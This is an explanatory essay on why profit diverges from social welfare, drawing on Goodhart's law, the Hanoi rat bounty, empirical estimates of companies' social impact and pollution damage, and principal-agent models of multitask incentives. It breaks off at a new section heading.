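# Profit as a proxy for welfare: why the two diverge and what changing the rules for everyone can do

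## What does it mean to call profit a proxy?

Profit is what remains of a company's revenue after it has paid its costs. In a market economy, it largely determines which companies grow, which close and where investors put their money. The usual defence of this arrangement is that profit roughly tracks the good a company does, since customers pay only for what they value, and costs reflect labour and materials that somebody else could have used. This defence treats profit as a proxy, a measure that is rewarded in place of the goal it stands for. The goal is welfare, the total of gains and losses to everyone affected. Proxies often stop tracking their goals once money depends on them, as happened with a bounty on rats in colonial Vietnam.

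In 1902 French officials in Hanoi feared that rats would spread bubonic plague through the city. They offered rat catchers a reward for every corpse, and when the heaps of corpses became a nuisance they asked for tails instead and opened the scheme to the whole population at one cent a tail, according to John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. The historian Michael Vann later found the daily tallies in a French archive. On the podcast Freakonomics he read out the highest, 20,114 rats for 12 June 1902. After about three months, Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, officials discovered that local people were farming rats, cutting off the tails and letting the animals go so that they could breed. Smugglers were also bringing rats in from the rest of northern Vietnam. When the payments stopped, John and colleagues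 add, people set their worthless rats free and the rat population surged. Plague broke out by 1906 and killed at least 263 people, as Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* reports. (Economists more often tell this story about cobras in British India, but the Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* calls that version a myth. The Hanoi tallies exist.)

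The officials' goal was fewer rats, and their proxy was the number of tails. Rat farming was gaming, which means raising the measure in ways that do not serve the goal. The result was a proxy failure, because paying for tails made the number of tails a worse guide to the number of rats. Economists would call the officials the principal, the party that sets an incentive, and the residents the agents, who respond to it. It was rational for the residents to farm rats because the city paid for tails.

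### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known name for this pattern, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money. Of the several ways to measure that quantity, each bank chose the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England for many years, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could account for some of the damage, but that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it to control something. He meant it as a throwaway line and, by his own account,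 based it only on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) uses wedding rings to explain why a regularity collapses in this way. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, the result would mostly be weddings without rings, and about as many births as before. The correlation held only while nobody interfered with ring sales. Goodhart adds that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set, so they may look away when they notice someone manipulating the figures.

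The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in a 1979 paper on how to judge social programmes. He argued that the more weight officials put on a number when they make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The standard example is a school whose funding depends on test scores. Its teachers have reason to teach to the test, and scores can then rise while pupils learn no more than before, or less. Goodhart's remark covers the loss of information, and Campbell's law adds damage to the activity itself. For profit, that damage is the more serious worry. Misleading profit figures are bad for investors, but it is worse if a company learns to earn its profit by polluting a river.

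Most people now quote the version from anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is catchier than Goodhart's sentence but arguably too strong. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of infections likewise remained a good measure for anyone trying to eradicate smallpox. On Davies's reading, Goodhart was warning more narrowly against steering by a stand-in for a quantity that nobody can observe directly. The advice that follows is to target the thing itself, as central banks now do with inflation.

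Both the narrower warning and the catchy one apply to profit. Society values profit only for the welfare it is supposed to indicate, and no instrument measures welfare directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. Davies's advice is therefore sensible, but we can follow it only partly.

### Why a rewarded measure drifts

John and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and a dozen similar sayings describe one process, in which rewarding or selecting agents on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. They give two conditions for this pressure. First, the measure must have consequences for the agents, and higher stakes increase the pressure. Second, the situation must be complex enough that an agent can raise the measure without advancing the goal.

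Suppose a teacher gets a bonus when the class scores well on a test. Explaining fractions well both educates the class and raises its scores. Discussing a novel may educate the class without changing its scores, while drilling the format of last year's questions raises scores but teaches little. The bonus is meant to encourage good explanation, but it also rewards drilling, so the teacher drills during time that would have gone to the novel. John and colleagues observe that the activity that raises only the measure often takes the least effort, as in Hanoi, where breeding a rat was easier than hunting one through a sewer.

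This can happen without anyone planning it. A social media company may want to entertain its users and rank videos by engagement, meaning the things users do that a company can count, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. If the ranking favours whatever holds attention, videos that hold attention without pleasing anyone will spread too. Competition between companies can work in a similar way. Managers who have never thought of cutting corners may lose ground to managers who have, and the survivors will be those with the profitable habit.

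John and colleagues do not claim that measures are useless. They chose the term "proxy failure" by analogy with "market failure", which does not mean that a market has stopped working altogether. Some measures have such a tight causal link to the goal that an agent can hardly raise one without the other. Others inflate but stay informative, as school grades may do when every grade rises but the better pupils still get the better ones. Sometimes the divergence grows so large that the scheme collapses, as the bounty did. We therefore need evidence in each case to tell how far a proxy diverges from its goal. The general account is also less settled than the examples suggest. John and colleagues say that the link they propose between complexity and failure has yet to be rigorously tested, and that they know of no single formal model that covers all the cases.

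John and colleagues think it is rarely possible to drop a proxy and reward the goal itself, and their reasons apply fully to welfare. Nobody can observe a product's welfare effects directly, and many of those effects lie in the future, where nobody can predict them well. An investor with money for one project out of fifty also has to rank the fifty, which in practice means reducing many considerations to a single number. Profit is observable, comparable across industries, and already in use, and any rival measure of a company's worth has to compete with those advantages.

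### The chain of proxies inside a company

Profit is one in a chain of proxies. In a typical listed company, the board pays a manager a bonus for hitting yearly targets, and the bonus is a proxy for the share price. The share price is a proxy for long-run profit, because investors pay for the earnings they expect, and long-run profit is a proxy for welfare. Any one of these proxies can fail while the others work.

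At the bottom, a sales department may judge its staff by how many phone calls they make. John and colleagues describe how staff may then keep their calls short to fit in more, although longer calls would have sold more. Their real example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where excessive sales incentives led employees to open accounts for customers without their knowledge. Higher up, a company can raise its share price by cutting spending that nobody will miss for years. At the top, a coal power station can earn an honest and lasting profit, with every bonus well designed, while its smoke makes people downwind ill.

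Fixing one link does not fix the next, and it can even make matters worse. Suppose a cigarette maker replaces a bonus scheme that rewards the wrong things with one that tracks long-run profit exactly. Its shareholders are better off, and the company now sells cigarettes more effectively. Whether the world is better off depends entirely on the link between profit and welfare, which the new scheme did not change.

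Oliver Braganza, one of the four researchers behind the unified account, says in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that markets discipline bad measures inside firms. A company whose internal indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive, and managers know that their jobs depend on catching the problem. John and colleagues contrast this with an old and probably invented story about a Soviet factory whose customers could not refuse what it made. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, and it turned out millions of flimsy ones. When they switched to weight, it made a single enormous nail. But Braganza adds that profit and consumption are also just proxies, and he doubts that pursuing them without limit serves long-term welfare.

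This discipline acts on firms from above and only requires them to be profitable. Bankruptcy removes a firm that deceives itself about its sales, but a whole industry of firms that pollute profitably can stay solvent indefinitely. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to persist where nothing selects or corrects whoever sets the incentive. For a market, that correction has to come from outside, mainly from law and public policy.

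### Who gains, who loses and who sets the rules

Profit leaves out some gains and losses that count towards welfare, including consumer surplus and externalities. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for a product minus what they did pay. Somebody who would have paid up to $10 for a meal and pays $6 has a surplus of $4, which is part of welfare but doesn't appear in the restaurant's accounts. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. Coal smoke is a harmful externality, and a vaccination that also protects the neighbours is a beneficial one. Economists have extensively studied the conditions under which profit matches welfare despite these omissions, and those conditions are hard to meet.

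An internality is a harm that buyers do to their later selves and do not take into account, such as the lung disease that someone develops at sixty from smoking at twenty. This idea is more contested than the others. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts' drug-taking reflects their preferences, and on that view there is no overlooked harm to correct. John and colleagues reply that this rules the problem out by assumption. The disagreement matters in practice because a company that sells to people against their longer-term interest looks useful on Becker and Murphy's view and harmful on the other.

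Welfare in this sense covers people everywhere, including those not yet born. Including people abroad and future generations matters because profit is likely to be the poorest guide to their welfare. A dissatisfied customer can stop buying, and a neighbour can sue or vote. A farmer in Bangladesh whose land floods because of carbon dioxide from American power stations is not their customer and cannot vote in the country that regulates them. Someone who will be born in 2090 cannot buy, sue or vote today. Such people's losses appear in a company's accounts only if somebody else puts them there.

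One response is to ask companies for unilateral restraint, where one company gives up profit for the sake of welfare while its competitors remain free not to. John and colleagues mention a parallel from education, in which Princeton University tried on its own to halt grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. A system-level change alters the rules or payments for all competitors, so that one that behaves well does not lose ground for it. The standard example is a Pigouvian charge, a tax or fee equal to the harm an activity does to others. If officials set it correctly, a tax on carbon dioxide emissions makes every emitter pay for the damage it causes out of its profit.

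Such a tax is what economists call a mechanism, a set of rules that turns what people do or report into outcomes and payments. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) that starts from a wanted outcome and works backwards to rules that would produce it. The Hanoi bounty was also a mechanism. It applied to every resident on equal terms and still led people to breed rats, so changing the rules for everyone doesn't guarantee that the new rules are the right ones. The rules may also not reach every competitor. A carbon tax in one country covers the companies that emit there, but a steelmaker across the border can keep competing without paying it.

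## When does profit track welfare, and how far apart are they in practice?

A company's contribution to welfare is a sum in which profit is one term:

welfare = profit + consumer surplus + worker surplus − externalities − internalities

Worker surplus is what employees earn beyond the least they would accept to stay. Someone who earns $50,000 and would stay for $45,000 has a surplus of $5,000. The formula subtracts externalities and internalities because it defines them as harms, so a beneficial externality is added instead.

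When a company chooses between two plans, profit is a good guide if the other terms are about the same under both, or higher under the more profitable one. It points to the wrong plan if the other terms are higher under the less profitable plan by more than the difference in profit.

### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which the pursuit of profit leads a market to an efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the theorem in its modern form in 1951.

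The conditions under which profit tracks welfare are demanding. Every buyer and seller must take prices as given because none is large enough to move them. There must be no externalities. Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade everything they care about, including goods delivered in the future and insurance against every risk. Buyers must know what they are buying and choose in their own interest.

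The proof relies on companies maximizing profit. Suppose some rearrangement of the economy would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Anna's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. By similar reasoning, everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. That income includes company profits, which are already as high as they can be at those prices, so no other way of producing things could yield goods worth more. The economy can't supply the new baskets, so the rearrangement is impossible.

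The argument depends on prices reflecting costs and benefits, and each condition rules out one way they can fail to do so. If a patent holder charges $100 for a medicine that costs $10 to make, a patient who would have paid $50 goes without it, and $40 of possible welfare is lost. Coal smoke is an externality, a cost that the price of electricity leaves out. Some markets are missing, so a 20-year-old welder cannot insure against the trade disappearing by 2050. If buyers can't tell a sound used car from a bad one, they pay the same for both, and dealers earn more on the bad ones.

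Even where every condition of the theorem holds, a market outcome can be efficient and still leave one person owning nearly everything. The market gives more weight to the wants of richer people, because what people would pay depends on how much money they have. If a rich man would pay $2,000 for an operation on his dog and a poor mother can raise only $50 for her child's antibiotics, the dog's operation counts for forty times as much in the market.

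### A factory with two designs

Externalities are the simplest case to put numbers on. Suppose a company is choosing between two factory designs. Both would make the same product, to be sold at the same price, but design A is cheaper to run and pollutes more.

| | Profit | Consumer surplus | Damage to others | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 20 | 30 | 60 | −10 |
| Design B | 15 | 30 | 10 | 35 |

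An owner who maximises profit picks A. The owner gains 5 by doing so and other people lose 50. Design A is worse than no factory at all, although it is the more profitable design and its customers are perfectly happy. (If the factory had to pay for its damage, A would lose 40 and B would earn 5, so the owner would pick B.)

Despite this example, profit and welfare could still be strongly correlated across the economy. Useless products mostly don't sell, so profitable products tend to be useful. But the owner of this factory is choosing between two versions of one product, which benefit buyers equally and differ only in the company's cost and the damage to others. We can therefore infer little from a correlation across companies about whether profit leads a given company to the right choice.

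### Valuable things that do not pay

Profit can also be too small a reward. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, William Nordhaus (2005) concluded that innovating American firms keep only a minuscule fraction of what technological advances are worth to society. In a 2004 version of the study, he put the share at about 2.2 per cent for 1948 to 2001. Most of the rest goes to consumers, as competitors copy the innovation and prices fall. This benefits consumers once the innovation exists, but it weakens the incentive to produce it. At a share of 2 per cent, an invention worth $100 million to the world would earn its inventor $2 million, so a company that had to spend $5 million developing it would have no financial reason to do so.

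Even without imitators, a company can lose money on a product that would add to welfare. Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, state the rule that a good is worth producing if revenue and consumer surplus together cover its cost, but a company needs revenue alone to cover it. Suppose a drug for a rare disease would cost $100 million to develop and almost nothing to manufacture. Patients value it at $150 million in total, but some can pay much more than others, so no single price would bring in more than $80 million. Developing the drug would add $50 million to welfare and lose the company $20 million. If the company could charge each patient the most that patient would pay, it would develop the drug, but the patients would have no surplus left.

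A company with market power may also choose the wrong quality for a product it does sell, a problem Michael Spence analysed in a 1975 article in the *Bell Journal of Economics*. A monopolist improves its product if doing so lets it raise the price or sell more, which depends on how much the improvement matters to marginal buyers, who are close to not buying. Welfare depends on what the improvement is worth to all buyers on average, but the price doesn't reflect how much committed buyers value quality, because they would have bought anyway.

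Suppose a railway has 100 daily passengers and its trains cost the same to run however full they are. Fifty passengers have no good alternative and would pay up to $15 a trip. The other fifty could drive and would pay at most $10. The railway charges everyone $10 and takes in $1,000 a day, since a fare of $15 would bring in only $750. Quieter carriages would cost $2 per passenger. They would be worth $6 a trip to each passenger in the first group and nothing to the second, a total benefit of $300 for $200. But if the railway keeps its fare at $10, it loses the $200 it spends on the carriages. If it raises the fare to $21, it loses the second group and makes $950 after paying for the carriages. Either way it makes less than $1,000, so it keeps the noisier carriages.

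A monopolist can also provide too much of a feature, which happens when wavering customers care more about it than loyal ones do. Spence pointed out that a regulator correcting this would need to know the average valuation of quality across all customers, which is hard to find out. Veiga and Weyl, in *Multidimensional Heterogeneity and Platform Design*, extend his analysis to platforms, where the users a company attracts are part of what it offers everyone else. For example, an advertiser of luxury goods cares how rich a newspaper's readers are. It is less clear how far this pushes platforms' prices from the best ones. Tan and Wright (2018), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, found that Weyl had misstated key formulas in an earlier paper, and that his results explained a platform's incentive to adjust a price but not the total error in it.

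### Profit taken from rivals

A business's profit can also exceed what it adds to welfare, even without pollution or deception. Suppose a town's only bakery earns $100,000 a year before rent. An identical bakery opens next door, takes half the customers, pays $30,000 a year in rent and equipment, and makes a profit of $20,000. But the town eats the same bread at the same price, the old bakery has lost $50,000, and the two together earn $30,000 less than the old one did alone. Economists call this business stealing. The newcomer's profit came from its rival, and the $30,000 spent on the second shop was wasted.

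If the newcomer had baked better bread or forced prices down, customers would have gained, and the town might have been better off overall. So to work out what one company adds to welfare, we have to include in the identity its effect on rivals' profits and any gains its customers get from the competition.

### What would be lost if a company closed

In *An Economic View of Corporate Social Impact*, Allcott, Montanari and colleagues (2023) tried to measure all of these terms for 74 large companies in 12 American industries. They define a company's impact as the welfare that would be lost if the company closed and its competitors kept operating. The figures here come from the 2025 revision of their working paper. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in February 2026.

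Most of the figures rest on a 2021 survey of about 3,500 people, which covered 11 markets, including cars, air travel, groceries, smartphones and cigarettes. Respondents named the brand they had last bought and said whether they would still have bought from the same company if its prices had been 25 per cent higher. On average, 63 per cent said yes. The more customers would stay, the harder the company is to replace and the larger its consumer surplus. Three quarters of BMW's customers said they would have stayed, compared with 29 per cent of Hyundai's. The researchers inferred profits from the same answers, assuming that each company sets its price to maximise profit and so charges a higher markup when customers are reluctant to leave. To estimate worker surplus, they asked employees whether they would stay after a 10 per cent pay cut, and 55 per cent said yes.

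For oil, the twelfth industry, they modelled the world market and assigned a fifth of the effects to the United States. They took estimates of harm from earlier research and put the harm from carbon dioxide at $190 a ton.

They calculated every total two ways. The unweighted version counts every dollar equally. The weighted version corrects for ability to pay by weighting each dollar in inverse proportion to its recipient's after-tax income. A dollar of corporate profit then counts for 12 cents, because most shares belong to rich people.

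The table shows Allcott and colleagues' results for five of the companies, in billions of dollars a year. The first six columns of figures are unweighted, and consumer surplus is net of internalities.

| Company | Consumer surplus | Profit | Effect on rivals' profit | Worker surplus | Effect of externalities | Total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (groceries) | 143.7 | 116.1 | −83.0 | 8.6 | −2.2 | 183.2 | 150.5 |
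| Toyota | 27.4 | 20.5 | −17.5 | 1.4 | −7.5 | 24.3 | 20.5 |
| Dr Pepper 7 Up | 17.3 | 18.2 | −11.8 | 0.7 | −4.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| Exxon | 45.0 | 4.3 | −44.4 | 0.0 | −8.5 | −3.6 | 16.4 |
| Philip Morris | −21.5 | 17.9 | −10.3 | 1.7 | −3.2 | −15.4 | −16.8 |

Walmart's grocery business has by far the largest impact, at about $151 billion a year in the weighted version. Allcott and colleagues report that consumer surplus is much larger than profit in their estimates, and Walmart's figures show why. Its profit of $116 billion is not much smaller than its consumer surplus, but $83 billion of that profit would go to other grocers if Walmart closed. The weights reduce the remaining $33 billion to about $4 billion.

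Philip Morris and Dr Pepper 7 Up make almost the same profit, but Philip Morris reduces welfare by about $15 billion a year, while Dr Pepper 7 Up increases it by about $20 billion. An investor who looked only at profit would miss this difference.

The figure for Philip Morris depends heavily on how much of the health cost of smoking smokers are assumed to overlook. Allcott and colleagues put that cost at $44.40 a pack and assume that smokers overlook about a third of it, which gives an internality of $14.65. Halving the internality can make the weighted impact of cigarette companies slightly positive, and Becker and Murphy's view that addicts overlook nothing would reduce it to zero. However, the estimate for a single company understates the industry's harm, because many smokers would switch brands if Philip Morris closed. When the researchers compare the whole industry's operation with its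 closure and divide the impact among the companies, Philip Morris's share is a loss of $55 billion a year, before weighting.

Most carbon-heavy companies have a positive estimated impact, including every carmaker and every airline except Frontier and Spirit, whose customers would readily switch to another carrier. But all seven oil companies in the study are slightly harmful when everyone's gains and losses count equally. Neither drillers nor drivers respond much to the oil price in the short run, so the price would jump if Exxon closed. Consumers would lose $45 billion and other oil producers would gain almost exactly as much, which leaves the climate damage to determine the result. The oil companies look beneficial only in the weighted version, in which drivers' losses count for much more than shareholders' gains. According to the paper's introduction, the average oil company turns harmful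 if the cost of carbon doubles, but the weighted impact stays positive in both the paper's robustness check and its company-by-company figures.

Among companies with a positive impact, differences in revenue account for 89 per cent of the differences in unweighted impact, on a logarithmic scale. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the way to have a large social impact is to make distinctive products that more people want, as many firms already do in pursuit of profit. This is the best quantitative support for the usual defence of profit, but I would give it only moderate weight.

 

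The model estimates profit and consumer surplus from the same survey answers, which makes them move together to some extent. Those answers are hypothetical, but the market shares they imply match outside data fairly well (correlation 0.83). The model covers only the first few years after a closure, before competitors could copy the missing products. It leaves out political lobbying and the treatment of suppliers' workers, and the only harm from production it counts is carbon dioxide.

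### Damage compared with profit and value added

Other researchers have measured only the damage and compared it with company profits. In *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023) used emissions data for roughly 15,000 listed companies around the world. They valued the damage from each company's direct emissions at $190 a ton and divided it by the company's operating profit. The damage averaged about 44 per cent of profit. A few heavy polluters pull that average up, and the median was closer to 4 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *Corporate Carbon Emissions Equated to 44 Percent of Profits*.

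The damage is concentrated in a few industries. *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?* attributes 89 per cent of it to utilities, materials, energy and transport. For banks and insurers, damage is less than 1 per cent of profit. Companies in the same line of business also differ. Among diesel railways, damage equals 31 per cent of profit at the 90th percentile and 14.7 per cent at the 10th. Some of that spread may reflect differences in profit, since a railway that raised its fares would lower its ratio of damage to profit without burning less diesel.

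These numbers are rough. Most companies do not report their emissions, so the data provider, Trucost, estimated the great majority of them. The researchers excluded loss-making companies and the highest and lowest 1 per cent of ratios. The average also scales directly with the price of carbon. At $51 a ton, the figure the Obama administration used, it would be about 12 per cent of profit.

In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) estimated the damage each American industry caused in 2002 by emitting air pollutants other than carbon dioxide, such as sulphur dioxide and fine particles. They used a computer model to trace how pollution spreads from each of 10,000 sources and whom it harms. For each source and pollutant in turn, they added one ton of emissions to the model and recalculated the damage for the whole country.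 They then multiplied the damage per ton by the tons emitted to get a total for each industry.

They compared this total with the industry's value added, which is the value of its output minus the inputs it buys from other industries. Value added is broader than profit because it includes wages. In seven industries the damage was clearly larger:

| Industry | Air pollution damage ÷ value added |
|---|---|
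| Solid waste incineration | 6.7 |
| Oil-fired power | 5.1 |
| Sewage treatment | 4.7 |
| Coal-fired power | 2.2 |
| Stone quarrying | 1.9 |
| Marinas | 1.5 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 1.4 |

Coal-fired power did the most damage in absolute terms, at $53 billion a year, about 94 per cent of it from early deaths. The damage came to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, when households were paying an average of 8.4 cents. Carbon dioxide would add to this, but Muller and colleagues valued its damage at only about $7 a ton.

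The size of these ratios depends on the value placed on a life. The main estimate uses $6 million per death, with a lower value for older people. Using $2 million instead lowers the ratio for coal to 0.8, and using $6 million at every age raises it to 5.6, but the ranking of industries barely changes. The data are also old. Muller later applied the method to 2005 and 2008, but American coal plants have cut their sulphur emissions steeply since then.

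A ratio above one does not mean an industry should close. The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the paper warns against that reading and says the industry pollutes more than it would if it bore the full cost. Sewage plants and incinerators also provide services worth more than the fees they charge, so their value added understates their benefit to people.

### Why these findings are compatible

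Most carbon-heavy companies add to welfare, even though carbon damage averages 44 per cent of profit and some industries do more harm than their entire value added. The factory with two designs shows how these findings can all be true. Under design B, the damage is 10 and the profit is 15, a ratio of 67 per cent, which is above the average that Greenstone and colleagues found. Yet the factory adds 35 to welfare, mostly through consumer surplus, which their ratio leaves out.

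Value added also leaves out consumer surplus. Suppose the factory pays 25 in wages, so design A's value added is 45 and its damage of 60 is a third larger. If buyers valued the product more, raising their surplus from 30 to 50, design A would add 10 to welfare, but its damage would still exceed its value added by a third.

The studies also cover different industries and count different harms. Allcott and colleagues looked mainly at consumer brands, with no power stations, quarries or incinerators in their sample, and did not count the soot and sulphur that dominate the estimates of Muller and colleagues. For oil companies, they included damage from the fuel that customers burn, which comes to $1.26 per dollar of sales, compared with 8 cents from production. Greenstone and colleagues counted only direct emissions, so their ratio for an oil company excludes drivers' exhaust.

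The most important difference is between closing a company and changing how it operates. Allcott and colleagues ask what would happen if a whole company disappeared, and find that people would be worse off without most companies. Those companies might still be able to do nearly as much good with far less harm, as coal power stations could have in 2002. Muller and colleagues estimate that an efficient limit on sulphur dioxide would have prevented roughly $30 billion of damage a year while slightly raising the cost of controlling emissions. Like the factory owner with design A, the power stations would have made less profit by operating more cleanly.

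## Why does harder pursuit of a measure make results worse?

If a power company pays its managers a small bonus for profit, they may only fix leaks and haggle over the price of coal, but for a very large bonus they may also switch off the equipment that cleans the smoke. A simple model from the economics of employment shows how a mild reward for a measure can do good when a strong reward for the same measure does harm.

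### Paying for part of a job

The economist George Baker developed the model in papers from 1992 and 2002. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) sets out a version simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a shop employs a salesperson who can put effort into selling and into care, such as checking that a product suits the customer. Call the two amounts a₁ and a₂, and write them together as a = (a₁, a₂). A unit of selling adds f₁ to what the shop wants to achieve, and a unit of care adds f₂. The goal is then

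f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

Nobody can observe the goal well enough to write it into a contract, so the shop pays a bonus of b for each point on a measure. A unit of selling earns g₁ points and a unit of care earns g₂, so the measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The strain of effort on the salesperson is ½|a|², where |a|² = a₁² + a₂². The squares make each further unit of effort more tiring than the one before.

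The salesperson adds effort of each kind until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Extra selling costs a₁ per unit and earns bg₁, so the salesperson stops at a₁ = bg₁. Likewise, a₂ = bg₂ for care, and the two equations together can be written a = bg. A larger bonus makes the salesperson work harder, while the measure determines how that effort is divided between selling and care.

The surplus is the value of the goal minus the cost of effort. (Pay only moves money from the shop to the salesperson, so it cancels out.) Putting a = bg into it gives

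surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

The gain grows in proportion to the bonus, but the cost grows with its square. If f·g is positive, the surplus is largest at

b* = f·g ÷ |g|²

It falls back to zero at twice that bonus and is negative beyond it.

If the shop could pay for the goal itself, the salesperson would choose a = f, and the surplus would be ½|f|². The best bonus on the measure yields a surplus of (f·g)² ÷ 2|g|². *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that this is cos²θ times the ideal surplus, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows. The shop loses nothing by using the measure if the arrows point the same way (cos²θ = 1), and no bonus is worth paying if they are at right angles (cos²θ = 0).

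For example, if f = (1, 2) and g = (1, 0), care is worth twice as much as selling, but only selling earns a bonus.

| | Selling | Care | Goal | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bonus of 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Ideal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Here b* is 1 and cos²θ is one fifth, so even the best bonus achieves only 0.5 out of a possible 2.5. No bonus on sales produces any care. Raising the bonus above 1 makes the result worse even though the goal keeps rising, because the extra selling, such as repeated calls to someone who has already said no, strains the salesperson more than it brings in.

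The goal itself can also fall. Suppose a garage pays its mechanics a share of the bills they run up. A unit of necessary work adds 1 to the goal, a unit of unnecessary work subtracts 2, and each adds 1 to the bill, so f = (1, −2) and g = (1, 1). With a bonus of b, a mechanic does b units of each, which changes the goal by −b and takes b² in effort. Every positive bonus therefore does harm, and the garage would do better to pay a flat wage.

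The American retailer Sears had roughly this problem. It paid mechanics in its repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Gibbons recounts that mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and that California officials prepared to close the repair business across the state. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

Changing the bonus can correct for scale but not for the angle. If the measure starts counting cents instead of dollars, the shop can divide the bonus by 100. But because a = bg, the mixture of effort is the same at any b.

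A measure is valuable if it leads people to do valuable things, and its correlation with the goal may reveal little about that. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the common mistake of judging a measure by this correlation. A division's yearly earnings and its parent company's share price may correlate well because both suffer in a recession, but a bonus on earnings still gives the division's managers a reason to neglect investments that pay off in ten years. A correlation between profit and welfare may likewise reveal little about whether pursuing profit leads people to do things that improve welfare.

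The share of the ideal surplus equals cos²θ only if the two kinds of effort are equally tiring and do not affect each other. Budde works through a case in which each kind makes the other easier. Only one kind serves the goal, but the measure rewards both equally, so the formula gives half the ideal surplus. The agent achieves three quarters, because some of the apparently useless effort makes the useful kind easier.

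Luck is a further reason to keep bonuses small. In the version of the model in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006), the best bonus for a single period is f·g ÷ (|g|² + rσ²), where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is how much chance affects the measure. Real contracts seem to follow this logic at least partly. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of bonus contracts for car dealership managers, reports that a measure's riskiness and distortion help explain how much weight firms put on it, and that firms use additional measures to balance the main one.

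### When the best bonus is none

The salesperson in this model takes no care, whatever the bonus, so a bonus on sales cannot reduce care. Real employees usually do some of every part of their job without extra pay, and time spent on one part leaves less for the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built both facts into an earlier model and found that the best bonus can be zero.

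One of their examples is a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a job with none of these is worth nothing to the owner. For a fixed fee, the builder does not mind working up to, say, eight hours a day, and will divide them however the owner asks. Suppose the value of the job is the hours spent on quality times the hours spent on speed, so that four hours on each gives a value of 16.

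Now the owner adds a small bonus for speed. An hour is equally tiring whichever way the builder spends it, but only an hour on speed earns the bonus, so the builder puts all eight hours into speed, and perhaps a ninth. Even with the ninth hour, the value of the job is 9 × 0 = 0, and it would also be zero with a smaller bonus.

The collapse is complete only because the builder is otherwise indifferent between the two tasks. A builder who takes pride in neat work would shift only some hours. But Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder one activity is to measure, the weaker the incentive should be for any other activity that competes with it for time.

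They think this explains why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial contracts often do, and commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder cannot simply rush. (Another plausible reason, which they acknowledge, is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and the deadline would then lapse.) Strong incentives can work well when few parts of a job go unmeasured. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a firm that fitted car windscreens, where output rose after the firm replaced salaries with payment by the piece.

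Ownership also matters. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants, and the managers typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Franchisees ran the rest, paying the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and keeping the remainder. A franchisee who lets a restaurant decay bears the loss in its value, so they have a strong incentive to maintain it as well as to sell burgers. A salaried manager has no such stake, and a sales bonus would give them a reason to neglect the restaurant.

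Company owners are like the franchisee when it comes to their own property. They keep each extra dollar of profit, apart from tax, and bear the loss if their machines wear out. But they have no matching stake in the air downwind of the factory, so they have a strong incentive to improve one part of welfare and hardly any to improve another.

An employer who cannot measure everything has options besides a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it helps to give one person the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for essay writing. Dropping the bonus may not be enough, though. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers on fixed salaries may still teach to the test if good scores later lead to a raise or a better class. Similarly, a company that abolishes profit bonuses may still promote the managers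 who report the most profit.

### Luck, extremes, false causes and opponents

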